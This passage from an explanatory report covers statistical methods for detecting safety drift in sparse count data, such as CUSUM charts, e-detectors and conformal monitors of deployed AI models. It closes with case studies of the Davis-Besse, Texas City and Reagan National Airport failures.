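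The NRC's records of safety concerns raised by workers illustrate how hard yearly counts can be to interpret, although a concern is not the same as a near miss. *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* lists 4 concerns from people at the Saint Lucie plant in Florida in 2023, 21 in 2024 and 3 in 2025. These totals fit three explanations equally well: conditions became worse in 2024, one problem prompted many people to write, or workers became more willing to speak.

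Fear of punishment can keep people from reporting near misses. Aviation has dealt with this since 1976 by having pilots send their reports to NASA instead of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend their licences. NASA's analysts can call a pilot to ask questions before they remove the name and other identifying details. The FAA will usually waive the penalty for breaking a rule unintentionally if the pilot reported it within ten days. Confidential reports are more useful than anonymous ones because an analyst who can't ask questions may never learn what happened.

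The protection also affects which events pilots report. A pilot who flew at the wrong altitude and suspects that air traffic control noticed has a strong reason to file a report, while one who made an equally dangerous mistake that nobody saw has less to gain. The reports are therefore useful for learning how things go wrong but poor for estimating how often.

Publishing results by company creates a similar problem. Vinnem would like RNNP to compare companies in more detail, so that the regulator can see which ones need to improve. But RNNP counts only leaks above 0.1 kg a second, and a company that expects to be compared with others has a reason to estimate a borderline leak at 0.09.

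Automatic recording does not depend on someone deciding to report. An airline can search its flight recorders for steep approaches, and a storage site can search its level readings for tanks that came close to overflowing. Recorders can miss a misunderstood instruction that happened to do no harm, and the count changes if somebody adjusts the threshold for counting an event. Automatic records are most valuable as a check on voluntary reports.

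Suppose a site's instruments record 50 near misses in a year and staff report 30, with 20 appearing in both sets. Staff have reported 20 of the 50 recorded events, or 40%. If they report other near misses at the same rate, their 30 reports imply about 75 near misses in total. The next year the instruments again record 50, but staff report 48, with 32 appearing in both sets. The reporting rate is now 64%, and the estimated total is still 75 even though reports have risen by 60%.

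The method assumes that staff are no more likely to report an event the instruments catch than one the instruments miss. If both sources mostly catch the dramatic events, the true total is higher than 75. The share of recorded events that staff report is still worth tracking from year to year, because it can show whether they are becoming more or less willing to report.

### Heinrich's ratio

Many safety programmes count minor events because they expect serious ones to follow in a fixed proportion. The idea comes from Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance engineer, who wrote in 1931 that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. If that ratio held everywhere, a company that halved its minor accidents would also halve its major ones, and it could count near misses without weighting them by how close they came.

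The ratio fails because different kinds of accident have very different chances of becoming serious. Suppose one trip in 1,000 leads to a serious injury, but one gas leak in 20 does. At a site with 1,000 trips and 20 leaks a year, we expect two serious accidents. Better lighting then halves the trips, but leaks double to 40. The site now has 47% fewer incidents, but we expect 2.5 serious accidents a year, 25% more than before.

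Two kinds of accident can decline at very different rates at the same workplaces. In Norway, Vinnem reports, gas and oil leaks fell from around 40 a year just after 2000 to six in 2012, or by about 85%. Serious injuries fell from around 50 to 23 over the same period, or by about 54%. Anyone who had used the fall in injuries to estimate the number of leaks in 2012 would have overestimated it by a factor of three. The mismatch was much worse at the Texas City refinery, where the injury rate improved while losses of containment increased.

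Recent data from American vehicle fleets also fit the ratio badly. In its 2026 road safety report, Lytx, which sells cameras for commercial vehicles, found that serious crashes were declining while minor incidents rose, according to Automotive Fleet (2026). Carrier Management (2026) reports increases of 5% in minor collisions and 16% in low-severity incidents. This evidence is weaker than Norway's because Lytx has a product to sell and a change in its mix of customers could produce the same pattern.

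Heinrich's reasoning works better within one accident sequence. Overfilled tanks and spills from overfilled tanks have the same causes, so fewer overfills should mean fewer spills. Even here, the ratio of spills to overfills can change, because it is the probability that the remaining safety layers fail. Leaving a bund's drain open, for example, raises that probability.

The ratio is therefore worth measuring at each site. Suppose a terminal has 200 minor overfills every year, but the number that spill beyond the bund rises from 4 to 12. The share that escape has tripled from 2% to 6%, so the terminal should inspect its bunds.

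## Detecting a real change in sparse and noisy data

When spills at a terminal rise from 4 a year to 12, chance is an unlikely explanation. If the average were still 4, there would be 12 or more spills in only about one year in 1,100. A rise from 4 to 6 is much weaker evidence of a change, because a terminal that still averages 4 will have 6 or more in about one year in five. Early drift usually looks like the smaller rise, so analysts need a rule for when to act.

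These figures assume a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events that occur at a steady rate. Its standard deviation is the square root of its mean, so counts that average 4 typically vary by about 2 in either direction.

### False alarms and delay

To judge how quickly an alarm detects a change, we also need to know how often it sounds when nothing has changed. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) measures false alarms by the *average run length*, the expected time until the first alarm if nothing ever changes. A weekly check with a 5% chance of a false alarm has an average run length of 20 weeks. Engineers also use the term for the average time from a real change to the alarm, so we can call that time the delay and the expected time to a false alarm the false-alarm interval.

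A stricter alarm limit lengthens both the average time between false alarms and the delay in detecting a real change. However, an analyst can choose the kind of chart, and some charts give a much shorter delay for the same false-alarm interval.

### Shewhart, EWMA and CUSUM charts

Suppose a safety fallback has intervened four times a week on average. A Shewhart chart tests each week's count separately, usually against a limit three standard deviations above the mean. Here the limit is $4 + 3\sqrt{4} = 10$, so a count of 11 or more triggers an alarm. If the rate hasn't changed, this happens by chance about once in 350 weeks. If the rate jumps to 16, there is a 92% chance of an alarm in the first week. If it rises only to 8, the alarm takes 5.4 weeks on average, because the chart doesn't combine evidence from successive weeks.

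An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart plots an average of the weekly counts that gives older weeks less weight. With a weight of 0.2, each new average is 20% of the latest count plus 80% of the previous average. The average varies less than the counts do, so a three-standard-deviation limit falls from 10 to 6. *Control Charts for Poisson Counts based on the Stein-Chen Identity* (2023) notes that a weight of 1 turns the chart back into an ordinary count chart.

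A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart adds up the amounts by which counts exceed a reference value, resetting the sum to zero whenever it would fall below zero. JMP, which makes statistical software, compares its default CUSUM with a Shewhart chart for normally distributed readings. The table gives the average number of readings before an alarm.

| Size of the shift, in standard deviations | Shewhart | CUSUM |
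|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The Shewhart chart is faster than the CUSUM only for large, sudden jumps. For a sustained shift of one standard deviation, the CUSUM needs about a quarter as many readings and raises fewer false alarms. An EWMA also suits small and gradual changes, and its plotted value can be read as an estimate of the current rate. A site can reasonably run a Shewhart chart for sudden failures alongside a CUSUM or an EWMA for drift.

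### A CUSUM on fallback interventions

To set up a CUSUM, the analyst first chooses a rise worth catching, here from 4 interventions a week to 8. For Poisson counts, the reference value that catches it soonest is

$$k = \frac{8-4}{\ln(8/4)} = 5.77.$$

Each week's sum is then $S_t = \max(0,\, S_{t-1} + x_t - 5.77)$, where $x_t$ is the week's count. Rogerson and Yamada, in *Approaches to Syndromic Surveillance When Data Consist of Small Regional Counts*, use the same method to watch for outbreaks of disease. With an alarm limit of 10, nine weeks might look like this:

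| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 4 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 3.7 | 6.9 | 9.1 | 12.4 |

The alarm sounds in week 9, although no single week came near the Shewhart limit. The sum was last at zero in week 3, which suggests that the rise began around week 4, so an investigator can start by asking what changed then. The EWMA described above would have passed its limit of 6 in week 7, but a fair comparison would first set both charts to the same false-alarm interval.

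The reference value, 5.77, is the count that is equally likely under true rates of 4 and 8. A count of $x$ is $2^x e^{-4}$ times as likely if the true rate is 8 as if it is 4, so each further intervention doubles the evidence for the higher rate. A sum of 10 therefore means evidence of $2^{10}$, or 1,024, to one. Shin and colleagues prove that, in general, if a chart signals when the evidence reaches $1/\alpha$ to one, its false-alarm interval is at least $1/\alpha$ observations. For a limit of 10 and weekly counts, that is at least 1,024 weeks, or about 20 years.

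The real interval is longer because the sum usually jumps past its limit instead of landing on it. Allowing for this overshoot gives about 5,600 weeks. Knoth's *Compute ARLs of Poisson CUSUM control charts* documents software that calculates an exact figure by treating the sum as a Markov chain, a process whose next value depends only on its current one.

| Chart | False-alarm interval | Delay after a jump from 4 to 8 |
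|---|---|---|
| Shewhart, alarm at 11 or more | 350 weeks | 5.4 weeks |
| CUSUM, limit 6 | 340 weeks | 3.5 weeks |
| CUSUM, limit 10 | 5,600 weeks | 5.3 weeks |

Raising the CUSUM limit by one roughly doubles the time between false alarms but delays detection by only about half a week. That is a very good trade-off as long as the baseline is right. If the true baseline is 5 instead of 4, false alarms come roughly every three years instead of once a century. A baseline of 4 measured over only ten weeks could easily be wrong by that much.

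The chart is also set up for the same exposure every week. In a week with half the usual operating hours, the analyst should halve both rates, which halves the reference value, and rescale the sum to match. Rogerson and Yamada make a similar adjustment for the seasons, because clinics see more chest infections in December than in July.

### Charts of the time between rare events

Weekly counts work badly for a relief valve that opens four times a year. Most weeks have a count of zero, and *SPC Charts for Rare Events* recommends plotting the time between events instead. Bourke (2021), in *CUSUM design for detection of event-rate increases for a Poisson process*, uses the sum

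$$C_i = \max(0,\, C_{i-1} + k - X_i),$$

where $X_i$ is the time since the previous event. Short gaps push the sum up and long gaps bring it down. To catch a doubled rate with one false alarm per 100 events, Bourke recommends a $k$ of 0.762 times the normal average gap and a limit of 3.60 times that gap. For the relief valve, with an average gap of 13 weeks, $k$ is 9.9 weeks and the limit is 47 weeks.

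The chart takes 12.6 events on average to detect the doubling. At eight openings a year, that is about 19 months. If the site accepts one false alarm per 25 events, or about one every six years, the delay falls to 7.5 events, or about 11 months. Larger rises take fewer events to detect. A chart that Bourke designed for a fivefold rise, again with one false alarm per 100 events, needs only 5.4 events, which take about 14 weeks at the higher rate. No chart will quickly detect a modest change in the rate of a rare event, so the site should also chart something more frequent, such as high-level alarms.

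Bourke's settings assume that events occur independently. He also tested gaps between events that vary more than independence would produce, with many very short gaps and some very long ones. In a moderate case, the chart designed to give one false alarm per 100 events gave one per 44. Valve openings may well cluster like this, since one bad batch of feedstock can cause several.

### A baseline that follows the drift

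Many monitoring systems update their baselines automatically. This saves staff work, but it can hide the changes that an early indicator should reveal.

Suppose the average number of weekly interventions starts at 4 and rises by 0.05 a week, reaching 8 after 80 weeks. A monitor calculates its baseline from the previous 12 weeks and sets a Shewhart limit above it. This baseline trails the true rate by six and a half weeks, so it is only about 0.3 below the current average. The limit has therefore risen to 16, and the chance of an alarm is 0.8% a week. If the limit were still set from the original baseline of 4, the chance would be 18%.

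The usual remedy has two phases. In Phase I, analysts use historical data to define a baseline for normal operation. In Phase II, they compare new data with that fixed baseline. They can still revise it when the plant changes for a good reason, but a named person should approve each revision and keep the old baseline on the chart. Otherwise, many small revisions may add up to a large one that nobody would have approved.

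### What seven events a year can reveal

The American nuclear regulator counted 74 precursors in ten years, about seven a year, with no significant trend. We can judge how much the lack of a significant trend means by calculating the test's *power*, which is its chance of detecting a real change.

Suppose the long-run average is 7 precursors a year and the regulator accepts at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. A single year must have at least 13 precursors to count as a warning. If the true rate rises by half, to 10.5, the chance of reaching 13 is only 26%. If it doubles, the chance is 64%, so the regulator would miss a doubling in about one year out of three.

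Using data from the whole decade helps less than one might expect. The table assumes 74 events in total, the same percentage rise each year and a two-sided test at the 5% level.

| Rise in the true rate from the first year to the tenth | Chance that the test detects it |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 20% |
| 100% | about 48% |
| 200% | about 85% |

A decade in which the danger doubled would therefore look the same as a stable one about half the time. Detecting a doubling with 80% power takes about 160 events over ten years, more than twice as many as the nuclear industry had. So when an organisation reports no trend, it should also state the smallest trend it could have expected to find.

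### Tests that stay valid at every look

An ordinary significance test is designed to be run once, at a time chosen in advance. A manager who tests at the 5% level every week and stops at the first significant result will eventually get a false alarm. Anytime-valid tests solve this problem by treating evidence as winnings from a bet.

The manager starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it each week by $2^x e^{-4}$, the same evidence ratio that the CUSUM uses. If the rate is still 4, the expected stake stays at 1, and Ville's inequality (1939) limits the chance of the stake *ever* reaching 20 to 1 in 20. The manager can therefore check every week and stop as soon as the stake reaches 20. With the nine weekly counts from the CUSUM example, the stake falls to 0.025 in the first three weeks, recovers to 14 by week 8, and reaches 134 in week 9.

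The weakness of this test is that the stake shrinks in ordinary weeks. After 100 weeks at an average of 4, it would be about $10^{-53}$. If the rate then doubled, the stake would take about 80 weeks to reach 20. A CUSUM avoids this by resetting the stake to 1 whenever it falls below 1. However, it loses the stronger guarantee, because a CUSUM that runs forever is certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

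*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) gets most of both advantages by dividing the stake among many bettors, each of whom holds cash until a different start date. The bettor who starts just after the change has lost nothing during the quiet period, so the delay grows with the logarithm of the quiet period instead of its full length. In our example, 100 quiet weeks would add about three weeks to the delay, apart from smaller effects. The paper also proves that no method with this kind of guarantee can avoid a logarithmic increase in delay. For a monitor that people will investigate and reset after each alarm, a long false-alarm interval is usually enough. The stronger guarantee is more useful where a single false alarm would shut down a service.

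The methods so far assume that the counts are Poisson. The *e-detectors* of Shin and colleagues need much weaker assumptions. To detect an improvement in the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, they assumed only that no game would end with a margin above 80 points and that the team's average margin had been −1 or worse. With a false-alarm interval of at least 1,000 games, the method detected the team's improvement in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned. An average of several e-detectors is also a valid e-detector, so an analyst who doesn't know whether to expect a small rise or a large one can run an e-detector for each and average the two.

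### Monitoring deployed AI models

*Conformal test martingales* apply the betting idea to data with an unknown distribution. The monitor gives each new input a score, such as the model's confidence in its answer, and ranks it among reference scores. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. The monitor bets that the ranks are not equally likely, and its winnings grow if new scores keep landing near one end of the ranking.

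Not every change in the data is harmful. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital model that predicts sepsis. The hospital needs no alarm if more of its patients are young adults, for whom the model already predicts well, but it does need one if a new strain makes children unusually ill. The method adapts to mild changes in the inputs by reweighting the reference data. It raises an alarm if the inputs differ too much from earlier ones, or if the same inputs begin to lead to different outcomes.

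A monitor that adapts to each mild change raises fewer unnecessary alarms, but it could also let a system drift a long way without raising an alarm. Operators who use one should also measure at least one safety margin against a fixed baseline.

Some conformal monitors add every new score to the reference pool, which brings back the moving-baseline problem. After a change, the pool gradually fills with post-change data and new scores begin to look typical. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) gives a formula for the ranking in which pre-change data make up a smaller share of the comparison as new observations arrive. If a change comes after 100 observations, about half the pool is post-change data after another 100.

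Liu and colleagues use a fixed reference set instead. In their experiments with simulated and image data, their monitor detected changes two to five times faster than earlier monitors when the change came after 4,000 to 8,000 normal observations. A fixed set is only a sample, so the monitor must allow for sampling error. With 1,000 reference scores and the simplest allowance at 95% confidence, the average rank has to move from the 50th percentile to beyond about the 54th before evidence of a change begins to accumulate. A smaller drift could continue for years without an alarm, so catching it requires a larger reference set.

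Standard conformal tests also assume that the scores are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) questions the value of this assumption when the monitored model produces the scores and keeps learning. Learning can change the scores even if the world stays the same, so an alarm may reflect the model's learning rather than a new danger.

### Watching many indicators at once

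If a company runs 100 CUSUMs that each give one false alarm in 5,600 weeks, it gets a false alarm about once a year. Each extra unit on the limit doubles the false-alarm interval, so raising each limit from 10 to about 16.6 is enough to bring the company-wide rate back to one in 5,600 weeks. This adds about three weeks to the detection delay.

Rogerson and Yamada faced the same problem when they monitored chest infections in 287 districts around Boston for 303 days. They wanted at most a 5% chance of any false alarm, so they set each chart to give a false alarm about once every 1.7 million days on average. The charts for 58 districts still gave an alarm. Cases across the region had risen by about 10%, so many of these alarms probably reflected one widespread increase. When Rogerson and Yamada combined each district with its neighbours, the number of charts that gave an alarm rose to 173.

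If drift affects many sites at once, as it might after a company-wide budget cut, a chart of the pooled count will usually detect it sooner than any site's own chart. Pooling can hide a change at a single site, so the company needs both kinds of chart. Rogerson and Yamada warn that a poor model of the expected counts will cause alarms even when nothing has changed. An alarm on only one of a hundred charts is a reason to check the data before stopping production.

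Trend tests also call for caution. Hunter tested nine groups of nuclear precursors and found one significant trend, a decrease at boiling-water reactors with a p-value of 0.05. If the nine tests were independent and nothing had changed, there would be a 37% chance of finding at least one trend this significant. That figure is approximate because the groups overlap, but the decrease is only weak evidence that those reactors have become safer.

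### Estimating the chance of contact from near contacts

A count of close encounters treats a vehicle that passes a pedestrian at 1.9 m the same as one that passes at 0.1 m. *Extreme value theory*, the statistics of unusually large or small values, uses the distances themselves to estimate the chance of an event that may never have happened.

The method sets a threshold, such as 2 m from contact, and studies how far encounters go beyond it. An encounter at 1.5 m has an excess of 0.5 m, and contact is an excess of 2 m. If the threshold is extreme enough, theory says that the excess $y$ usually follows approximately a generalised Pareto distribution:

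$$P(\text{excess} > y) = \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The scale $\sigma$ sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape $\xi$ determines how quickly the tail decays. At $\xi = 0$ the formula becomes the exponential $e^{-y/\sigma}$. If $\xi$ is negative, the excess cannot be larger than $\sigma/|\xi|$.

Suppose 1% of encounters come within 2 m, with an exponential excess and a scale of 0.4 m. The probability of contact is then $0.01 \times e^{-2/0.4} = 6.7 \times 10^{-5}$ per encounter, or about one in 15,000. Small changes in the tail alter this estimate greatly:

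| Scale | Shape | Contact probability per encounter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m | 0 | $6.7 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 0.5 m | 0 | $1.8 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| 0.4 m | 0.1 | $1.7 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| 0.4 m | −0.1 | about $1 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 0.4 m | −0.2 | 0 |

A year with 5,000 encounters would give about 50 close ones. With 50 values, the standard error of the estimated shape is about 0.14, so it would hardly be possible to distinguish between any of these shapes. Yet contact is impossible under one of them, and under another it is more than twice as likely as under the exponential.

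The same 50 values would also be a poor test for drift. If the scale rose from 0.4 m to 0.5 m, the contact probability would nearly triple, but detecting the rise with 80% power would take about 300 close encounters before the change and 300 after. A change in how often encounters come within 2 m is much easier to detect. If the share of encounters that close doubled from 1% to 2%, the yearly count would rise from about 50 to about 100.

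Extrapolation also assumes that encounters at 0.1 m follow the same pattern as those at 1.5 m. A driver who notices the danger may brake hard in the last metre, which makes contact rarer than the formula predicts. If a controller's sensor stops working at close range, contact may be more common than predicted. A contact probability should therefore come with the range that different plausible shapes would give, and somebody should check it against real crashes before relying on it. For monitoring drift, the share of close encounters and the scale of their excess are safer quantities to track.

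### Do systems slow down before they tip?

All these methods need either a baseline or a margin. The ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues argued in 2009 that some systems, such as lakes that suddenly fill with algae, show warning signs even when nobody knows where the boundary is. As such a system approaches a tipping point, the forces that pull it back to its normal state weaken, so it recovers more slowly from small disturbances. Scientists call this *critical slowing down*.

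In a simple model, slower recovery from disturbances raises both the variance of the readings and their *autocorrelation*, which is how closely each reading resembles the one before it. The model is $x_{t+1} = \phi x_t + \text{noise}$, where $x$ is the distance from the normal state and $\phi$ is the share of a disturbance that remains after one step. Half of a disturbance is gone after one step at $\phi = 0.5$, but only after nearly seven steps at $\phi = 0.9$. As $\phi$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the autocorrelation rises too, and the variance, which is proportional to $1/(1-\phi^2)$, roughly quadruples.

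Experiments support the theory. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) cites several in which researchers tested these signals by manipulating living systems, including whole lakes. The paper objects instead to evidence from studies that look back at systems already known to have collapsed.

To test that practice, they simulated 1,000 populations that had a tipping point but were not moving toward it, because conditions stayed constant. Even so, 266 collapsed by chance. Before collapsing, these populations were more likely than the others to show rising variance and autocorrelation. A population can reach the threshold by chance only if it has several declines in a row, and such a run looks like slow recovery. A researcher who studied only the collapsed populations would wrongly conclude that the signals had predicted an approaching tipping point.

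Boettiger and Hastings argue that the signals were false warnings even though the populations did collapse. In their account, each population was still likely to recover when the signal appeared, because the pull toward its normal state was as strong as ever. They did not find this bias when they fitted a specific model of an approaching tipping point, but they don't claim that this method is immune to it.

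Their objection rules out a common way of testing Scheffer's theory, though it doesn't refute the theory itself. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013) add in *Early warning signals* that some sudden shifts happen without any slowing down, and that the slowing is hard to detect even when it occurs. Scarce data is one obstacle. With 50 weekly readings in each of two years, a rise in autocorrelation from 0.5 to 0.7 could easily be due to chance.

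Slower recovery is a sensible indicator where a known feedback keeps the system safe. If a pressure controller takes 40 seconds to settle after a disturbance that it used to correct in 10, an engineer should find out why. But much of the drift in industry does not weaken any feedback. Operators who fill a tank a little closer to the brim each month may still correct every error as quickly as before, so recovery time would give no warning before the tank overflows.

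## What the records showed before three accidents, and why no one acted

A control chart helps only if someone acts on its signals. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, BP's Texas City refinery and Reagan National Airport in Washington, most of the warning signs were large enough to notice without a chart, and people and instruments recorded them for years while work went on as usual. Fifteen people died at Texas City and 67 in Washington. Davis-Besse was a near-accident because workers found the damage before the reactor's lid gave way.

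### Davis-Besse: far below the limit, far above normal

Davis-Besse cools its reactor with pressurised water that contains boric acid. Sixty-nine metal tubes, called nozzles, pass through the reactor's lid, most of them for the control rods. During the 1990s some of the nozzles cracked and water leaked onto the lid. In one spot the acid eventually ate through more than six inches of carbon steel, leaving only a stainless-steel lining about 0.3 inches thick to hold the water in. The lining was not designed to withstand the pressure.

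Plants track *unidentified leakage*, the coolant lost through leaks whose source is unknown. The NRC allowed up to 1 gallon per minute. FirstEnergy's *Confirmatory Action Letter Response* (2002), the owner's investigation, puts the normal rate at 0 to 0.03 gallons per minute when the plant is "tight". The investigators also traced two less obvious records of acid in the air, which fouled the coolers that chill the reactor building and clogged the filters of the building's radiation monitors. The table combines their account with GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report on the same years by the agency that audits the US government for Congress.

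| Period | Unidentified leakage, gallons per minute | Cooler cleanings | Life of a monitor filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 to mid-1998 | about 0.06 or less | rare | about 30 days |
| November 1998 to May 1999 | up to 0.8 | 17 | shortening from March |
| June 1999 to May 2000 | 0.15 to 0.25 | 2 | 1 to 3 weeks |
| June 2000 to May 2001 | 0.15 to 0.25 | 9 | 1 to 3 weeks, then about 3 days |
| June 2001 to February 2002 | a further rise of 0.10 to 0.15 from October | 0 | about 2 days by November |

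The peak of 0.8 came mainly from leaking safety valves, which staff repaired in May 1999. If the valves had been the only problem, leakage should have returned to its old level after the repair, but it stayed several times higher. The NRC nevertheless concluded in an inspection report that the repair had been effective.

The change was easy to detect. Single readings vary by 0.05 to 0.1 gallons per minute from day to day. If the standard deviation is 0.1 and the readings are independent, an average of 30 daily readings has a standard error of about 0.018. Even a leak rate of 0.15 is then more than six standard errors above the 0.03 of a plant with little leakage, so a chart of monthly averages would have shown the change within the first month.

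Nobody had to act on such a change as long as the rate stayed below 1 gallon per minute, but much smaller leaks could still damage the lid. One of FirstEnergy's models put the leak from the worst crack at only 0.025 gallons per minute, a fortieth of the limit, though others gave much higher figures. According to NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, tests had shown that boric acid could corrode steel at about 4 inches a year at leak rates too small for the plants' detection systems to measure directly. Some NRC staff knew of these tests, but many did not.

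Inspecting the lid directly would have been a far more sensitive way to detect a leak. FirstEnergy calculates that a leak of 0.00001 gallons per minute could leave ten cubic inches of deposits in one fuel cycle, which would be easy to see on a clean lid. But the lid was dirty, and engineers could not see its centre through the small inspection holes. The company had put off cutting larger holes for more than a decade, mainly because of the cost.

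### How good were the other signals?

The cooler record is weaker evidence than the 17 cleanings suggest. In October 1998 staff deliberately broke the discs that had kept leakage from the safety valves out of the building's air. Fouling resumed in November, so those valves probably caused much of it. The 11 cleanings after the repair are stronger evidence. At the time, engineers blamed leaking flanges above the lid and repaired some of them in April 2000. They could not rule the flanges out until a 2002 inspection found none leaking.

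Even with hindsight, FirstEnergy calls the link between the coolers and the nozzles circumstantial. The hardest fact to explain is that the coolers stopped needing cleaning in May 2001, when the nozzle leak should have been growing. The investigators admit they can only guess why. The coolant may have contained less boric acid late in the fuel cycle, or the particles may have become coarse enough to settle before they reached the coolers. A manager who tracked only how often the coolers needed cleaning would have concluded that the problem had gone away nine months before the plant shut down.

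The deposits on the filters were more specific evidence. Any coolant leak can leave white boric acid, but by May 1999 the deposits had turned yellow or brown. A laboratory found that they were mostly iron oxide, which meant that steel was corroding somewhere in the building. A second analysis suggested a steam leak. Nobody explained the source of the iron oxide, although the leaking flanges could account for the acid.

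Staff looked for the source, especially during shutdowns in 1999 and 2000, but they also took several steps that dealt only with the symptoms. In August 1999 they installed four large air filters, which made no noticeable difference, and took them out in October. In 2001 they moved one monitor's sampling point to a place where its filters clogged slightly less. The alarm kept sounding, partly because damaged fuel had made the coolant more radioactive, so that November they removed the cartridges that collected radioactive iodine. GAO reports that the monitors became clogged and inoperable hundreds of times between 1998 and 2002, and that cleaning the coolers became routine maintenance.

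The brown deposits appeared almost three years before workers found the cavity. The best opportunity to act came in April 2000, when the plant was shut down for refuelling and engineers found red, rusty acid on the lid. They planned 30 hours of work to clean the lid and spent 282, but some deposits remained. The lid was due back on the reactor during the next shift, so managers accepted its condition, and nobody wrote an evaluation to justify leaving the acid there.

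The plant ran for almost two more years. The NRC preliminarily estimated that it could have run for another 2 to 13 months after February 2002 before the lid failed, though the agency stressed how little it knew about how the cracks and corrosion grew.

### Why every rating stayed green

In April 2000 the NRC introduced its Reactor Oversight Process to rate each plant. The company reports performance indicators, such as coolant leakage and failures of safety equipment, and NRC inspectors report their findings. The NRC rates each indicator and finding on its colour scale from green to red.

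The NRC's *Action Matrix* uses these ratings to place each reactor in one of five columns. A reactor in the first column receives only routine inspections. The NRC's regional office responds to reactors in the next two columns, and the whole agency responds to those in the last two. Responses range from a meeting with managers to an order to shut down. The NRC explains that even a single white indicator or finding obliges it to take set actions, such as an additional inspection.

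This action rule fixes consequences in advance, but it failed at Davis-Besse because nothing triggered it. GAO found that the plant received only green ratings from the start of the new process until workers discovered the cavity. Leakage was within its limit, so inspectors did not treat it as significant. The new process also restricted inspection reports to issues of more than minor significance. Reports in 1999 had mentioned the acid and rust, though only as a "distraction to plant personnel", but reports after the change omitted them.

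Good ratings also reduced the chance of finding a problem. The regional office was short of staff and gave less attention to plants it considered good performers. Fewer inspections lead to fewer findings, which keeps the ratings good.

GAO concluded that the process could not detect early signs of deteriorating safety. It recommended that the NRC develop a way to assess each company's safety culture, meaning the priority its people give to safety in practice, and watch for trends. The NRC refused, saying that such assessments were subjective and that getting involved in a company's organisation would amount to managing it. GAO replied that it was asking the NRC to monitor trends, not to tell companies how to organise themselves.

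The NRC's objection about subjectivity is fair for a company's attitudes, on which two inspectors could easily disagree, but it doesn't apply to a leak rate, a filter's life or the number of times a fault recurs. The NRC task force recommended action levels for adverse trends in unidentified leakage, which would have addressed the gap at Davis-Besse without anyone judging attitudes. NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident* reports that the agency has since improved its lid inspections and trained inspectors to detect corrosion and leakage. It has also changed its reviews of safety culture so that it can recognise a decline sooner.

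The NRC also had no guidance for deciding whether to shut down a plant. In August 2001, after dangerous cracks were found at another plant, it asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until Davis-Besse's next refuelling, in spring 2002. NRC staff judged the plant against five safety principles borrowed from the guidance for licence changes. In September they concluded that it met only one of the five, but the guidance did not cover what to do in that case. The NRC drafted a shutdown order, then agreed to let the plant run until 16 February 2002.

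GAO called the NRC's position a Catch-22 because the agency wanted direct proof of a leak before it would order a shutdown, but only an inspection during a shutdown could provide that proof. The NRC's estimate of the added risk of core damage was $5.4 \times 10^{-5}$ a year, more than five times the level at which the agency generally rejects a licence change under its guidance, and it left out corrosion. The NRC disputed GAO's account of the risk figures and said its guidance was sufficient, with senior managers deciding unusual cases.

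### Texas City: when abnormal start-ups were the norm

On 23 March 2005, operators at Texas City restarted a distillation tower and overfilled it. Flammable liquid flowed through the relief valves into a blowdown drum, an old vessel whose stack opened directly to the air. The liquid spilled from the top of the stack, and its vapour exploded.

The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) examined the unit's computer records and found that in most start-ups over the previous five years, the tower had reached abnormally high levels and pressures. The operators filled it so high because too little liquid could interrupt the flow and damage the furnace. The level gauge covered only a short section near the bottom of the tower, so they could not tell how far above that section the liquid had risen. On the day of the explosion, the gauge showed a normal, slowly falling level while the tower filled almost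 to the top.

The CSB also found eight serious releases of flammable material from the same drum and stack between 1994 and 2004. They differed from the accident only in that the material did not ignite or no one was nearby. BP had considered connecting the drum to a flare, which would have burned the vapour safely, but had not done so.

The refinery's most prominent safety figure, its injury rate, had been improving. Abnormal start-ups had been a warning sign for at least five years, and the releases for more than ten. Yet BP did not investigate the start-ups as near misses, and no rule required anyone to explain one start-up before beginning the next. Supervisors allowed the final start-up even though staff had reported faults in the level instruments and a pressure-control valve.

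The official limit at Davis-Besse was too loose to give a warning. Texas City had limits that were set for good reasons, but operators repeatedly went past them until doing so became the usual way to start the tower.

### Washington: thirteen close encounters a day

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner approaching Runway 33 at Reagan National Airport collided over the Potomac River. Within six weeks, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had used existing records to count earlier encounters between helicopters and airliners there.

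| Measure | Period | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 |
| Within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 85 |
| Alerts in which an airliner's collision-avoidance system told its pilots how to avoid a helicopter | 2011 to 2024 | at least one a month |

The airport had about 944,000 airline take-offs and landings in the first period, so encounters within a mile happened once for every 62 of them, or about 13 times a day. Encounters in the closer category happened once every two weeks on average. According to the NTSB, the helicopter may have been above the maximum altitude for its route in more than half of the cases that triggered the monthly alerts.

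Helicopters that kept to the route did not have much room either. They could fly at up to 200 feet along the river, and an airliner descending to Runway 33 could pass as little as 75 feet above a helicopter at that altitude. Even if both crews did everything correctly, an altimeter error of 75 feet could eliminate that separation.

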